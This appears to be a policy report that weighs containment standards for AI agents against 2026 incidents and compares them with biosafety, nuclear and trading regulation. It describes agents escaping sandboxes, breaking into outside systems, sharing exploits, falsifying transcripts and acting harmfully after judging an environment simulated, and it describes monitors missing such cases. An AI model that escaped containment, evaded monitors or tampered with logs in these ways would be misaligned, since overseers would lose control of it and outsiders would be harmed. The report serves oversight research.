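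## Would a containment standard have prevented the 2026 incidents?

A rule requiring operators to check that a test network is closed would probably have prevented all the known break-ins that began with an accidental internet connection. It probably would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Rules about monitoring and stopping agents would have helped more in that case.

### Accidents, escapes and deliberate connections

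The Tom's Guide article *AI agents are going rogue* distinguishes OpenAI, whose agents got around restrictions, from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which blamed misconfigured test environments. All the accidental connections, including the one in Google's May case, happened in tests run by one company, Irregular.

A rule works well against this kind of mistake because the remedy takes little effort and the mistake doesn't change in response to the rule. Before the run, someone tries to reach a public website from inside the test network, and if the page loads, the test doesn't start. That person doesn't need to know how capable the model is. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls such precautions "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred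 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A rule against an agent that is looking for gaps is harder to write. OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the July attack. On July 9 its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software. A checklist can require operators to repair only the flaws that someone has already found.

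Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that relying only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. She still wants uniformly enforced minimum standards, but ones that address what leads models to cheat on tests.

In the remaining cases, the operator had connected the agent on purpose. The UK's AISI did so for its cyber evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so for the everyday tasks that led to the Medicare intrusion, the visa applications and the false homicide tip. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against confusing a sandbox escape with an agent exceeding its authority on a connection it was given. Checking for isolation does not help in such cases, because the operator already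 knows the connection is open.

Many smaller cases are hard to classify. Tom's Guide reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites.

### What each requirement would have changed

The entries below are judgements based on the published accounts, and no investigator has tested them. "Prevented" means no outsider would have been affected.

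| Incident | Isolation verified before the test | Live monitoring | Duty to stop at the first sign | Certified outside tester | Physical disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Probably no effect | Probably prevented the break-in, if staff had acted on the alert | Probably prevented, if OpenAI had needed to explain the cause before restarting | No effect, as OpenAI ran the test itself | Prevented, but agents could still have attacked OpenAI's own systems |
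| Irregular's tests of Anthropic, Google and Meta models | Prevented | Shortened, possibly prevented | No effect without monitoring | Possibly prevented | Prevented |
| AISI's cyber evaluation | No effect | Shortened, possibly prevented | Little effect, as staff stopped within an hour of the alert | No effect | Prevented, at the cost of realism |
| Everyday tasks on live websites (Medicare, visa forms, homicide tip) | No effect | Possibly prevented; victims would probably have heard sooner | No effect without monitoring | No effect | Prevented, but the tasks would have been impossible |

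The duty to stop could have made the most difference at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. While agents could still use the message board and the unintended internet access, OpenAI kept training the model that later led the attack. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. Stopping in May might therefore have cut off the access and also given the model less chance to learn the behaviour. But the rule would have had to cover training as well as cyber evaluations.

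A duty to stop also needs a condition for restarting. OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering the July 5 takeover, before the leaders in charge understood what agents had been using the service for. If they had been required to explain that before restarting, someone might have connected the takeover with what the internal team had seen in May.

Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work in Anthropic's cases, where each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why monitoring is difficult. The company says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that existing tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. These are serious problems for a monitor that looks for behaviour resembling an attack. In a sealed test, a monitor can instead look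 for any traffic to a public address, which is a violation whatever the agent is doing.

Certification is the hardest requirement to judge. Several leading developers already trusted Irregular, so it would probably have earned a certificate based on reputation or written procedures. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to real companies, but it missed a little-known domain. It says the problem came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. A certifier would need to settle that disagreement, because an open connection across several scenarios would suggest that nobody was checking connections.

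Anthropic has since resumed outside testing of its unreleased models under new rules for the testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. This is a private form of certification in which Anthropic, as the customer, certifies the testers.

Physical disconnection, which Jessica Ji recommended to Gold, is the only requirement in the table that would have protected outsiders in every case, but it also rules out some legitimate work. OpenAI could have copied the necessary software into a disconnected test cluster beforehand, but an agent can't research public spending on medicine without a connection. Disconnection also wouldn't have protected OpenAI from its own agents, which had administrator access to one of its research clusters by July 19. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process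 for containing them, although Irregular argues that some tests need a connection to be realistic.

Operators could also have given agents tasks they could finish and a way to give up, neither of which involves restricting networks. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. In several of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic's January incident began after a model tried to abandon its task and couldn't. But AISI also found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation.

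Written limits would probably have helped too. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. But in similar re-runs, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

### OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on what better safeguards would have done. It wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations at the time, but it says the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

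OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Its technical report describes a similar result for Codex, its coding product, as preliminary. OpenAI also tried a separate tool that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In each run it was tried on, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

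These results make it more plausible that monitoring would have helped. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour in this incident, so the results may not apply to an unfamiliar incident. A fairer test would use the monitors as they were before the attack, or try the new ones on an incident their designers had never seen.

False alarms matter as much as detections. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught the attack, but staff would soon have ignored its alerts. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have had to investigate 200 false alarms, each with a 30-minute deadline under OpenAI's new rule. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate with its claim.

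An alert more than a day ahead might also have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents ran code in the customer's application there about 44 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. An alert also prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, as OpenAI's June alert showed.

The hundredfold reduction is a best case, since OpenAI says the tendency "can" fall that far. Even then, a hundredth of the roughly 700 attacking agents is seven, which might still be enough if one of them found a way out and told the others. OpenAI compared its production set-up with one that had much lighter instructions and different surrounding software, so it is unclear which difference mattered. If the instructions caused most of the reduction, test operators could easily adopt them, but they would need to check that a more cautious model still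 showed its full hacking ability.

OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, because the results suggest that its products are safe and that its repairs address the problem. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR's inquiry did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report. Agents then escaped from another sandbox in September, after OpenAI had begun introducing the new controls.

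Anthropic's equivalent tests are more convincing because some results are unflattering. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The safeguards in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. That monitor would still have satisfied a law that required "monitoring" without specifying what the monitor must catch.

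### One in 23,500 and one in 12

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that AISI's tests went wrong more than 1,900 times as often.

Every agent in AISI's evaluation had open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have no internet connection. An agent with no route to the internet can't use it to break into a company, however reckless the agent is. Anthropic also counted only unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems, while AISI included actions such as trying to deceive a volunteer.

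AISI's runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The mix of models also mattered, since Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the other five models had no recorded cases in 44 combined runs. AISI also used a single hard challenge on two simulated networks, whereas Anthropic's runs covered many tasks.

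Anthropic's break-in rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. After its wider search, it had found seven runs with break-ins among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell because the search added a vast number of transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking, and not because the models had become safer.

Comparing models fairly would require giving each one the same tasks, instructions, working time and internet access, and counting the same acts. It would also require treating runs in which agents shared accounts or messages as a group. Reviewers would need to estimate how many acts they missed, which they could do by planting known examples in the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

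The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's simulated replications. In a faulty test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures compare models under the same conditions, but Anthropic isn't sure how well they predict behaviour on the real internet. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated.

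A regulator would need separate rates for how often containment fails and how often an agent does harm once it can reach outsiders. Containment standards mainly reduce the first, while training and clear instructions reduce the second. Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 combines the two, but AISI's 8% reflects only the second because its connection was always open.

### How an inspector could check

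An inspector could start by trying to reach the internet from inside the test network, which would have exposed the mistake in Irregular's tests. But at OpenAI, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the compromised service failed on July 6, after staff had rebuilt it, and agents still got through about 35 hours later. An inspector who tried the obvious ways of connecting that afternoon could well have passed the system.

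A tougher inspection would have a capable AI model attack the sandbox. OpenAI is developing regular tests of this kind with its own models. Choosing the model is difficult. An older one may miss a weakness that the new model would find, but using the new model means running the dangerous system before anyone knows whether the sandbox can contain it. The inspector could reduce that risk by physically disconnecting the cluster during the attack, but might then be unable to test some escape routes.

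Inspectors can more easily test how people respond. Without warning, an inspector could make a harmless but forbidden connection from the test network and time how long someone takes to stop the run. That drill would have tested the weakness at OpenAI in June, when the response failed even though the alarm worked. It would also have shown that nobody was watching the connection during Irregular's tests.

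Inspectors should treat records with care because agents may alter them. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Inspectors shouldn't have to rely on the company's word, and could check the transcripts against network records kept where agents can't reach them.

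A yearly inspection wouldn't be enough. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over a few days can open security gaps. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and someone can register a real domain that matches a fictional target at any time. A practical standard would require an automatic check before every run, with a record that the operator can't edit. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the checks.

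False assurance can make an incident worse. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently in the Irregular tests if its instructions had mentioned the internet connection instead of ruling one out. A certificate can also give people false confidence if it leads them to watch a sandbox less closely. It should therefore list which routes out of the sandbox the inspector tested and which model attacked them, and it should lapse when the operator wants to run a more capable model.

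AISI's incident shows that expertise doesn't remove the need for such limits. The institute publishes its own guidance on sandboxing and would be an obvious choice to inspect British tests. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledged it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

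AISI's sandbox held and its staff responded quickly, so the incident is a poor argument against government inspection. It does give good reason not to let any evaluator certify its own tests. AISI plans to have METR review what happened, and a binding standard could make such outside reviews routine for government evaluators as well as companies.

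## What containment rules have achieved in biological laboratories and nuclear plants

Gold compares AI agents with dangerous viruses, assuming that biologists work under strict rules against leaks. In practice, some of those rules are law and others are only advice, and two well-documented escapes began in laboratories that governments had licensed and inspected. Nuclear power has tighter licensing, and people often cite its industry body as proof that companies can regulate themselves. No one can show what would have happened in either field without its rules, but investigators have examined in detail how containment failed in both.

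### Four levels of laboratory containment

A biosafety level (BSL) is a combination of laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features. More dangerous organisms require higher levels. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* (2014), a staff memo, credits the system to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the National Institutes of Health.

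| Level | Typical hazard | Practice | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes unlikely to make a healthy adult ill | Basic hygiene | Open bench, coat and gloves | Ordinary laboratory |
| BSL-2 | Disease that doctors can usually prevent or treat | Restricted access | Gowns, gloves and eye protection; a ventilated cabinet for work that creates spray | Doors that close themselves |
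| BSL-3 | Serious or fatal disease that people can catch by breathing | Controlled access and health checks | All open work in cabinets; respirators where needed | Two sets of doors; air flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal disease with no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air | Separate building or sealed zone that treats its own air and waste |

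The layers back each other up. If a worker in a BSL-3 laboratory spills a sample outside the cabinet, the respirator still protects the worker and the inward airflow still protects the corridor.

Regulators adjust the containment levels to the work. Paul Logan of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, told a House of Commons inquiry that a laboratory handling a biological agent that can't travel through the air may get permission to leave out the airborne precautions (*Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Sixth Report*). Another witness warned that staff take the top level's label less seriously when organisms that don't need that level are gradually added to it.

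### Which rules are law

The main US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, describes the four levels but is only guidance. A private company can generally depart from it without breaking federal law if the organism it works with is not on any federal list, although ordinary workplace safety rules still apply.

The Federal Select Agent Program is legally binding and covers more than 60 organisms and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. A laboratory must register and pass an inspection before it can hold any of them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Certain experiments need advance approval. Under the regulations, laboratories must also write a safety plan and should consider the manual when they do, which gives its advice some legal force. A legislature could similarly require AI developers to write a containment plan that takes the ten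 NIST, NSA and CISA practices into account.

European Union Directive 2009/41/EC requires containment only for genetically modified micro-organisms; other laws cover natural pathogens. Anyone using these modified organisms in a laboratory or factory must assess the risk, assign the work to one of four classes and apply the containment measures for that class. Work in the two highest classes can't start until a national authority consents.

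In 2007 British regulators required a licence for work on dangerous animal diseases, 20 days' notice for work on dangerous human diseases, and permission for work on the riskier genetically modified organisms. The Health and Safety Executive preferred rules based on risk assessment to licences, which the government's reviewer, Sir Bill Callaghan, had called more rigid. Oxford University's biological safety officer thought licensing was, if anything, more rigorous than risk assessment. After hearing both views, the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee recommended requiring permission before any work at the top two containment levels. A similar rule for AI would require developers to get approval before running a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards, but not before every test.

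### What the Select Agent Program's numbers show

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it oversaw 230 organisations at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year. Laboratories reported 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needle prick or an animal bite. None of the releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory. Eight of the nine losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth.

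Only 83 of the releases came from registered laboratories. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories testing samples from patients, where staff may handle a sample on an open bench before they learn what it contains. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment, 876 were at unregistered laboratories. The two groups do different work, so these figures don't prove that registration makes a laboratory safer, but they do show how much exposure happens where people don't know what they are handling. Anthropic's staff also didn't know what they were handling during Irregular's tests.

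The programme says that since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public. Some workers have fallen ill, however. A researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university didn't report it until a campaign group found out the following year. The CDC suspended the university's work with listed organisms, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. The case shows that the accuracy of the annual counts depends on laboratories' willingness to report.

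The effect of the rules is also hard to separate from the effect of a fall in risky work. The programme had 324 registered organisations in July 2014 and 230 at the end of 2024. Some may have left because compliance cost too much, which would reduce accidents but also research. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the materials.

### Foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. In 2007 only the Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, and Merial, a vaccine company, had licences to work with the live virus in Britain. Both were at Pirbright in Surrey, where Merial rented part of the site. On August 3, tests confirmed the disease at a nearby farm, and the strain turned out to be one that both organisations had been using.

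The air filters and pressure controls had worked. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) identifies a drain as the most likely weak point. Merial had grown about 12,000 litres of virus around the time of the infection, and its chemical disinfection probably didn't kill all the virus in the waste. The waste then ran through pipes to a final treatment plant that the institute managed for both organisations. The pipes were officially part of the highest level of containment, but they were old and leaked. Virus probably got into the soil, and contractors' vehicles probably carried it off the site. Spratt couldn't prove this route or establish whether the virus came from Merial or the institute.

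The disease reached eight sets of premises, and officials had 2,160 animals slaughtered. The last EU export restrictions ended on December 31.

The regulator had knowingly accepted part of the danger. Its official in charge told Anderson (*Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, 2008) that he knew live virus was probably entering the drains but trusted the final treatment to kill it. Inspectors usually visited once a year but didn't test any equipment. The institute, Merial and the government's farming department (Defra) had talked for several years about replacing the pipes but hadn't found the money.

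Defra was badly placed to force repairs to the drains. It issued the licences, carried out the inspections and was also the institute's main customer at Pirbright. It assigned less than half of one vet's time to regulating all the laboratories in the top category for animal diseases, and the maximum fine for breaking a licence was £5,000. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked. Defra officials rejected that criticism and told the committee that the site's managers were responsible for preventing leaks.

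Defra had made Merial's new licence conditional on better drains and an agreement to share information with the institute. In a second leak that November, a faulty valve released live virus into the drainage system, and the improved drains contained it. But the institute told Anderson that nobody had informed it that Merial was producing vaccine again. An inspector could test the drains before approving the licence, but the agreement relied on the two organisations to keep each other informed.

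The shared pipe resembles the internal service that OpenAI's agents used to install software. Each existed mainly for another purpose, but containment depended on it. A containment standard for agents should therefore cover every service that a test environment shares, including those that a supplier or another team maintains.

### Anthrax at the CDC, 2014

In the American case, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria in June 2014. Staff treated anthrax with chemicals to kill it, then checked for growth after 24 hours, although the method they had borrowed recommended 48. They saw no growth, believed the anthrax was dead, and sent it from the high-containment laboratory to laboratories with less protection.

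CDC laboratory staff had planned to destroy the test plates straight away, but a mechanical problem delayed them. Eight days after the original check, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on one of the plates. Without the delay, the CDC might never have known that anything was wrong.

The CDC feared at first that it had exposed as many as 84 staff to anthrax, but nobody fell ill. Its director testified in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* (Frieden, 2014) that the risk had been very small, because the material that left the laboratory had been in acid for 24 hours, whereas the material on the plate had been in acid for only ten minutes. The main cause of the incident was that no senior scientist had reviewed and approved a written plan for the experiment.

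Inspectors had visited the campus's BSL-3 laboratories nine times since 2005. After the exposure, a team from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found that nobody had confirmed that the chemical method worked on anthrax, which forms tough spores. The team also found anthrax in unlocked refrigerators in an unrestricted corridor, and had to track down missing containers. NBC News' *Anthrax Fail* quotes a congressional committee's statement that earlier inspectors had identified numerous safety problems in CDC laboratories in the previous 18 months, including broken equipment and neglected filters. Those faults were different from the one that led to the exposure.

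The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two others in 2006. Frieden admitted that the CDC had responded to individual incidents without dealing effectively with the wider pattern. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had also been shipping live anthrax that it believed was dead. The Army's investigation found that samples from 17 suspect batches had gone to 194 laboratories over 12 years.

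Part of the explanation is that inspectors had no rule to enforce. According to a preliminary hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Select Agent Program didn't require laboratories to identify cases in which they had failed to kill an organism. In 2017 the programme began requiring laboratories to kill organisms with a method they had shown to work.

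Irregular's tests failed in a similar way, because the people running them relied on a belief about containment that nobody had checked.

### Fragmented oversight

The GAO has reported since 2009 that no single federal agency is responsible for all high-containment laboratories, so nobody knows how many the country has or needs. As a result, some oversight was duplicated and some was missing. About 15% of organisations registered with the Select Agent Program were inspected by more than one federal agency within two years, while a laboratory working only with unlisted organisms might have had no federal inspections.

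The GAO also objected that the programme partly regulated itself, because the CDC and the USDA run it and both have laboratories that it oversees. In 2012 the two agencies agreed that the USDA would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, but in 2017 the GAO found that the programme still wasn't structurally independent and might not be directing its inspections at the riskiest work. The Center for Public Integrity (2017) reported that as many as 10,000 trainees had worked with a toxin that could have killed them in tiny doses. At a hearing in November 2017, Representative Morgan Griffith said that the programme kept repeating its failures.

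AI oversight could easily develop the same faults. The bills in Congress would give roles to the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, the NSA and NIST, and some of these agencies also test or use advanced models. Funding is another weakness, since regulators have to inspect every year, even without an accident. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) had to limit its work during a 43-day lapse in federal funding in 2025.

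### Defence in depth and licensing in nuclear power

Defence in depth means that no single failure, human or mechanical, should be enough to cause a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels. The operator first tries to prevent faults, then to detect and correct them before they become accidents. If an accident happens, safety systems keep it within the limits the designers planned for. If it goes beyond those limits, further measures keep the damage inside the plant. The last level is the emergency response outside the plant, including evacuation.

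The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 showed the value of the later levels of protection. A valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The thick containment building kept almost all the radioactive material inside.

At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, several layers of protection failed together. The earthquake cut off outside power, then the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and the equipment that distributed their electricity, and three reactors melted down. The plant had many safeguards, but too many of them depended on the site staying dry.

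In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces defence in depth through licences. A company needs the NRC's approval to build a reactor and to run it, and the reactor's operators need their own licences. NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant. The reactor's licence lists the safety equipment that must be working. If something on the list breaks and staff can't repair it within a set time, they have to shut the reactor down.

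A licence of this kind would have settled in advance whether OpenAI could restart testing after the July 5 takeover, instead of leaving the decision to its staff.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, visit each plant and rate how well its managers run it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

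INPO doesn't publish its plant reports. Secrecy encourages staff to be frank, but outsiders can't check whether INPO is too lenient.

American plants have improved greatly since then. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By 2010, the average was below one. According to the Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000, and around 90% or higher since. Output isn't a direct measure of safety, but a plant that keeps breaking down can't run at 90%. No commercial reactor in the United States has had a meltdown since 1979.

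INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, many plants also passed to larger companies that earned more when their reactors ran without interruption, but this happened too late to explain most of the fall in automatic shutdowns. INPO's work, the NRC's rules and operators' growing experience affected every plant over the same period, so the figures can't separate their effects.

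The nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown gave the owner a reason to listen, and after INPO sent its board a scathing assessment, the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a largely admiring study of INPO, concludes that its influence depended partly on the NRC's power to step in.

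Oversight by both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not guarantee that serious damage will be found in time. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither body had caught the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks. The NRC later fined the company $5.45 million, a penalty INPO had no power to impose.

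Japan offers a rough test of peer review without a strong regulator. In 2005, its nuclear industry created a body partly modelled on INPO. After the Fukushima disaster, a parliamentary investigation found that the companies had captured the agencies that were supposed to regulate them. One disaster, especially one that began with an extraordinary tsunami, can't settle whether an industry body can make up for a weak regulator, but Japan's experience provides no evidence that it can.

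INPO's record supports self-regulation backed by a regulator. If the White House's task force lets AI companies regulate themselves, it will have no power of its own to order a shutdown like the one the NRC ordered at Peach Bottom.

AI companies would also find it harder to copy INPO's openness among members. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies and lost little by showing another utility how they ran a plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers. But AI companies share one of the utilities' motives, since an accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them.

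### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

Biology's hazard tiers would work well for AI models. Few people would require the same containment for a model that summarises memos as for one told to break into computers, just as no one keeps baker's yeast in a BSL-4 laboratory. But biologists usually know how dangerous an organism is before they choose a level, whereas cyber evaluations are meant to find out how dangerous a model is. A new model should therefore start in the strictest tier and move down only on evidence that it is less dangerous. Regulators would then have to let models move down promptly, or the strictest tier would fill with harmless ones and staff would stop taking it seriously.

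Naming a responsible officer also makes sense for AI. Every organisation in the Select Agent Program must appoint a "responsible official" with the authority to make sure it follows the rules. The British committee wanted each shared site to identify a "controlling mind", which Pirbright had lacked. A similar rule could have made one named person at Irregular or Anthropic responsible for the test connection.

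Naming a responsible official doesn't guarantee that anyone takes charge in an emergency. The CDC had such an official in 2014. Yet Dick (2014), in *Testimony of Dr. Jere Dick*, told Congress on the USDA's behalf that the CDC had no clear, single manager overseeing its response. Drills would reveal this sort of confusion before a real incident.

Independent layers of containment also help, but the arithmetic behind them is less reassuring when applied to AI agents. Suppose an escape requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million. But an agent can keep trying. If each attempt on a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The layers may also not be independent, because a password that opens one may open the next.

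### Where it breaks

Safety records from biology and reactor engineering probably overstate how well the same number of layers would contain an AI agent, because an agent can search for a way out. When network controls blocked one route, OpenAI's agents found another, and they passed discoveries to each other. At Pirbright, water carried the virus out through a leaking pipe. If the pipe had been sound, the virus could not have searched for another route, such as the air vents.

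Nuclear security is a better guide here than nuclear safety because it deals with intelligent opponents. American plants must defend against the kind of attack the NRC specifies, and at least once every three years the NRC tests each plant with a mock assault by a trained team. The equivalent for AI is to have a capable model attack the sandbox, as OpenAI is starting to do. An advantage of the nuclear version is that the regulator designs and judges the exercise. But an AI regulator would have to repeat the test far more often than every three years, because the attackers improve within months.

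Reactors also change slowly, so a regulator can spend years studying a design that will run for decades. The newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about 15 years after the owner applied for a licence. A frontier model may be obsolete long before a years-long review is finished, so a licence for AI would have to cover the developer's test facilities and procedures, which change less often than its models. Biology already works this way to some extent. A laboratory in the Select Agent Program renews its registration every three years and requests an amendment when it changes its rooms or its work.

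The last difference is commercial. Merial could kill the virus before selling the vaccine, but a developer can't remove a commercial agent's access to outside systems without removing much of its value. The laboratory model therefore fits cyber evaluations much better than everyday deployment. Industries whose automated systems also have to stay online are more likely to provide useful precedents for deployed agents.

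## What rules for automated trading and electricity grids have achieved

Stockbrokers and power companies can't isolate the systems they need to control, because trading programs have to reach an exchange and grid operators have to send commands to distant equipment all day. Mistakes in either field can spread within minutes. US regulators have had binding rules for both for at least 15 years, long enough to see how companies comply and how they fail.

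### Checking orders before they leave

An investor has to go through a broker to trade on a US stock exchange, and the broker is legally responsible for every order that carries its identifying code. By 2010 many brokers let hedge funds and other customers use that code to trade at high speed. Some brokers didn't check the orders first, an arrangement known as "naked" access, and trusted customers who said they had their own controls.

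The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The same document contains the SEC's remedy, Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. Brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Automatic checks must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake, such as a duplicate. The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" so that customers can't loosen their own limits, though a broker may hand some checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that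 the controls comply with the rule.

The rule specifies where the checks must sit and what they must catch, but lets each broker choose the limits. It is therefore part prescriptive rule and part management rule.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on August 1. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

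Knight had written new code for its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight's programmers reused the old function's on-switch for the new code. In 2005 they had moved the counter the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and they hadn't tested the function since.

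A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on August 1, the switch started the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders it had already filled.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. The loss brought the company close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

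From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and the router. These emails could have warned Knight, but it hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. After that, senior staff saw a huge position building up, but the technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected. While trying to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers too.

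### Why the rule didn't prevent it

The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, but Knight wasn't complying with it.

| What the rule required | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block mistaken orders before they reach the market | Checks earlier in the process, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Block orders that would exceed the firm's capital limits | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing that stopped orders when the account passed it |
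| Keep a written description of the controls | A description that was incomplete and partly wrong |
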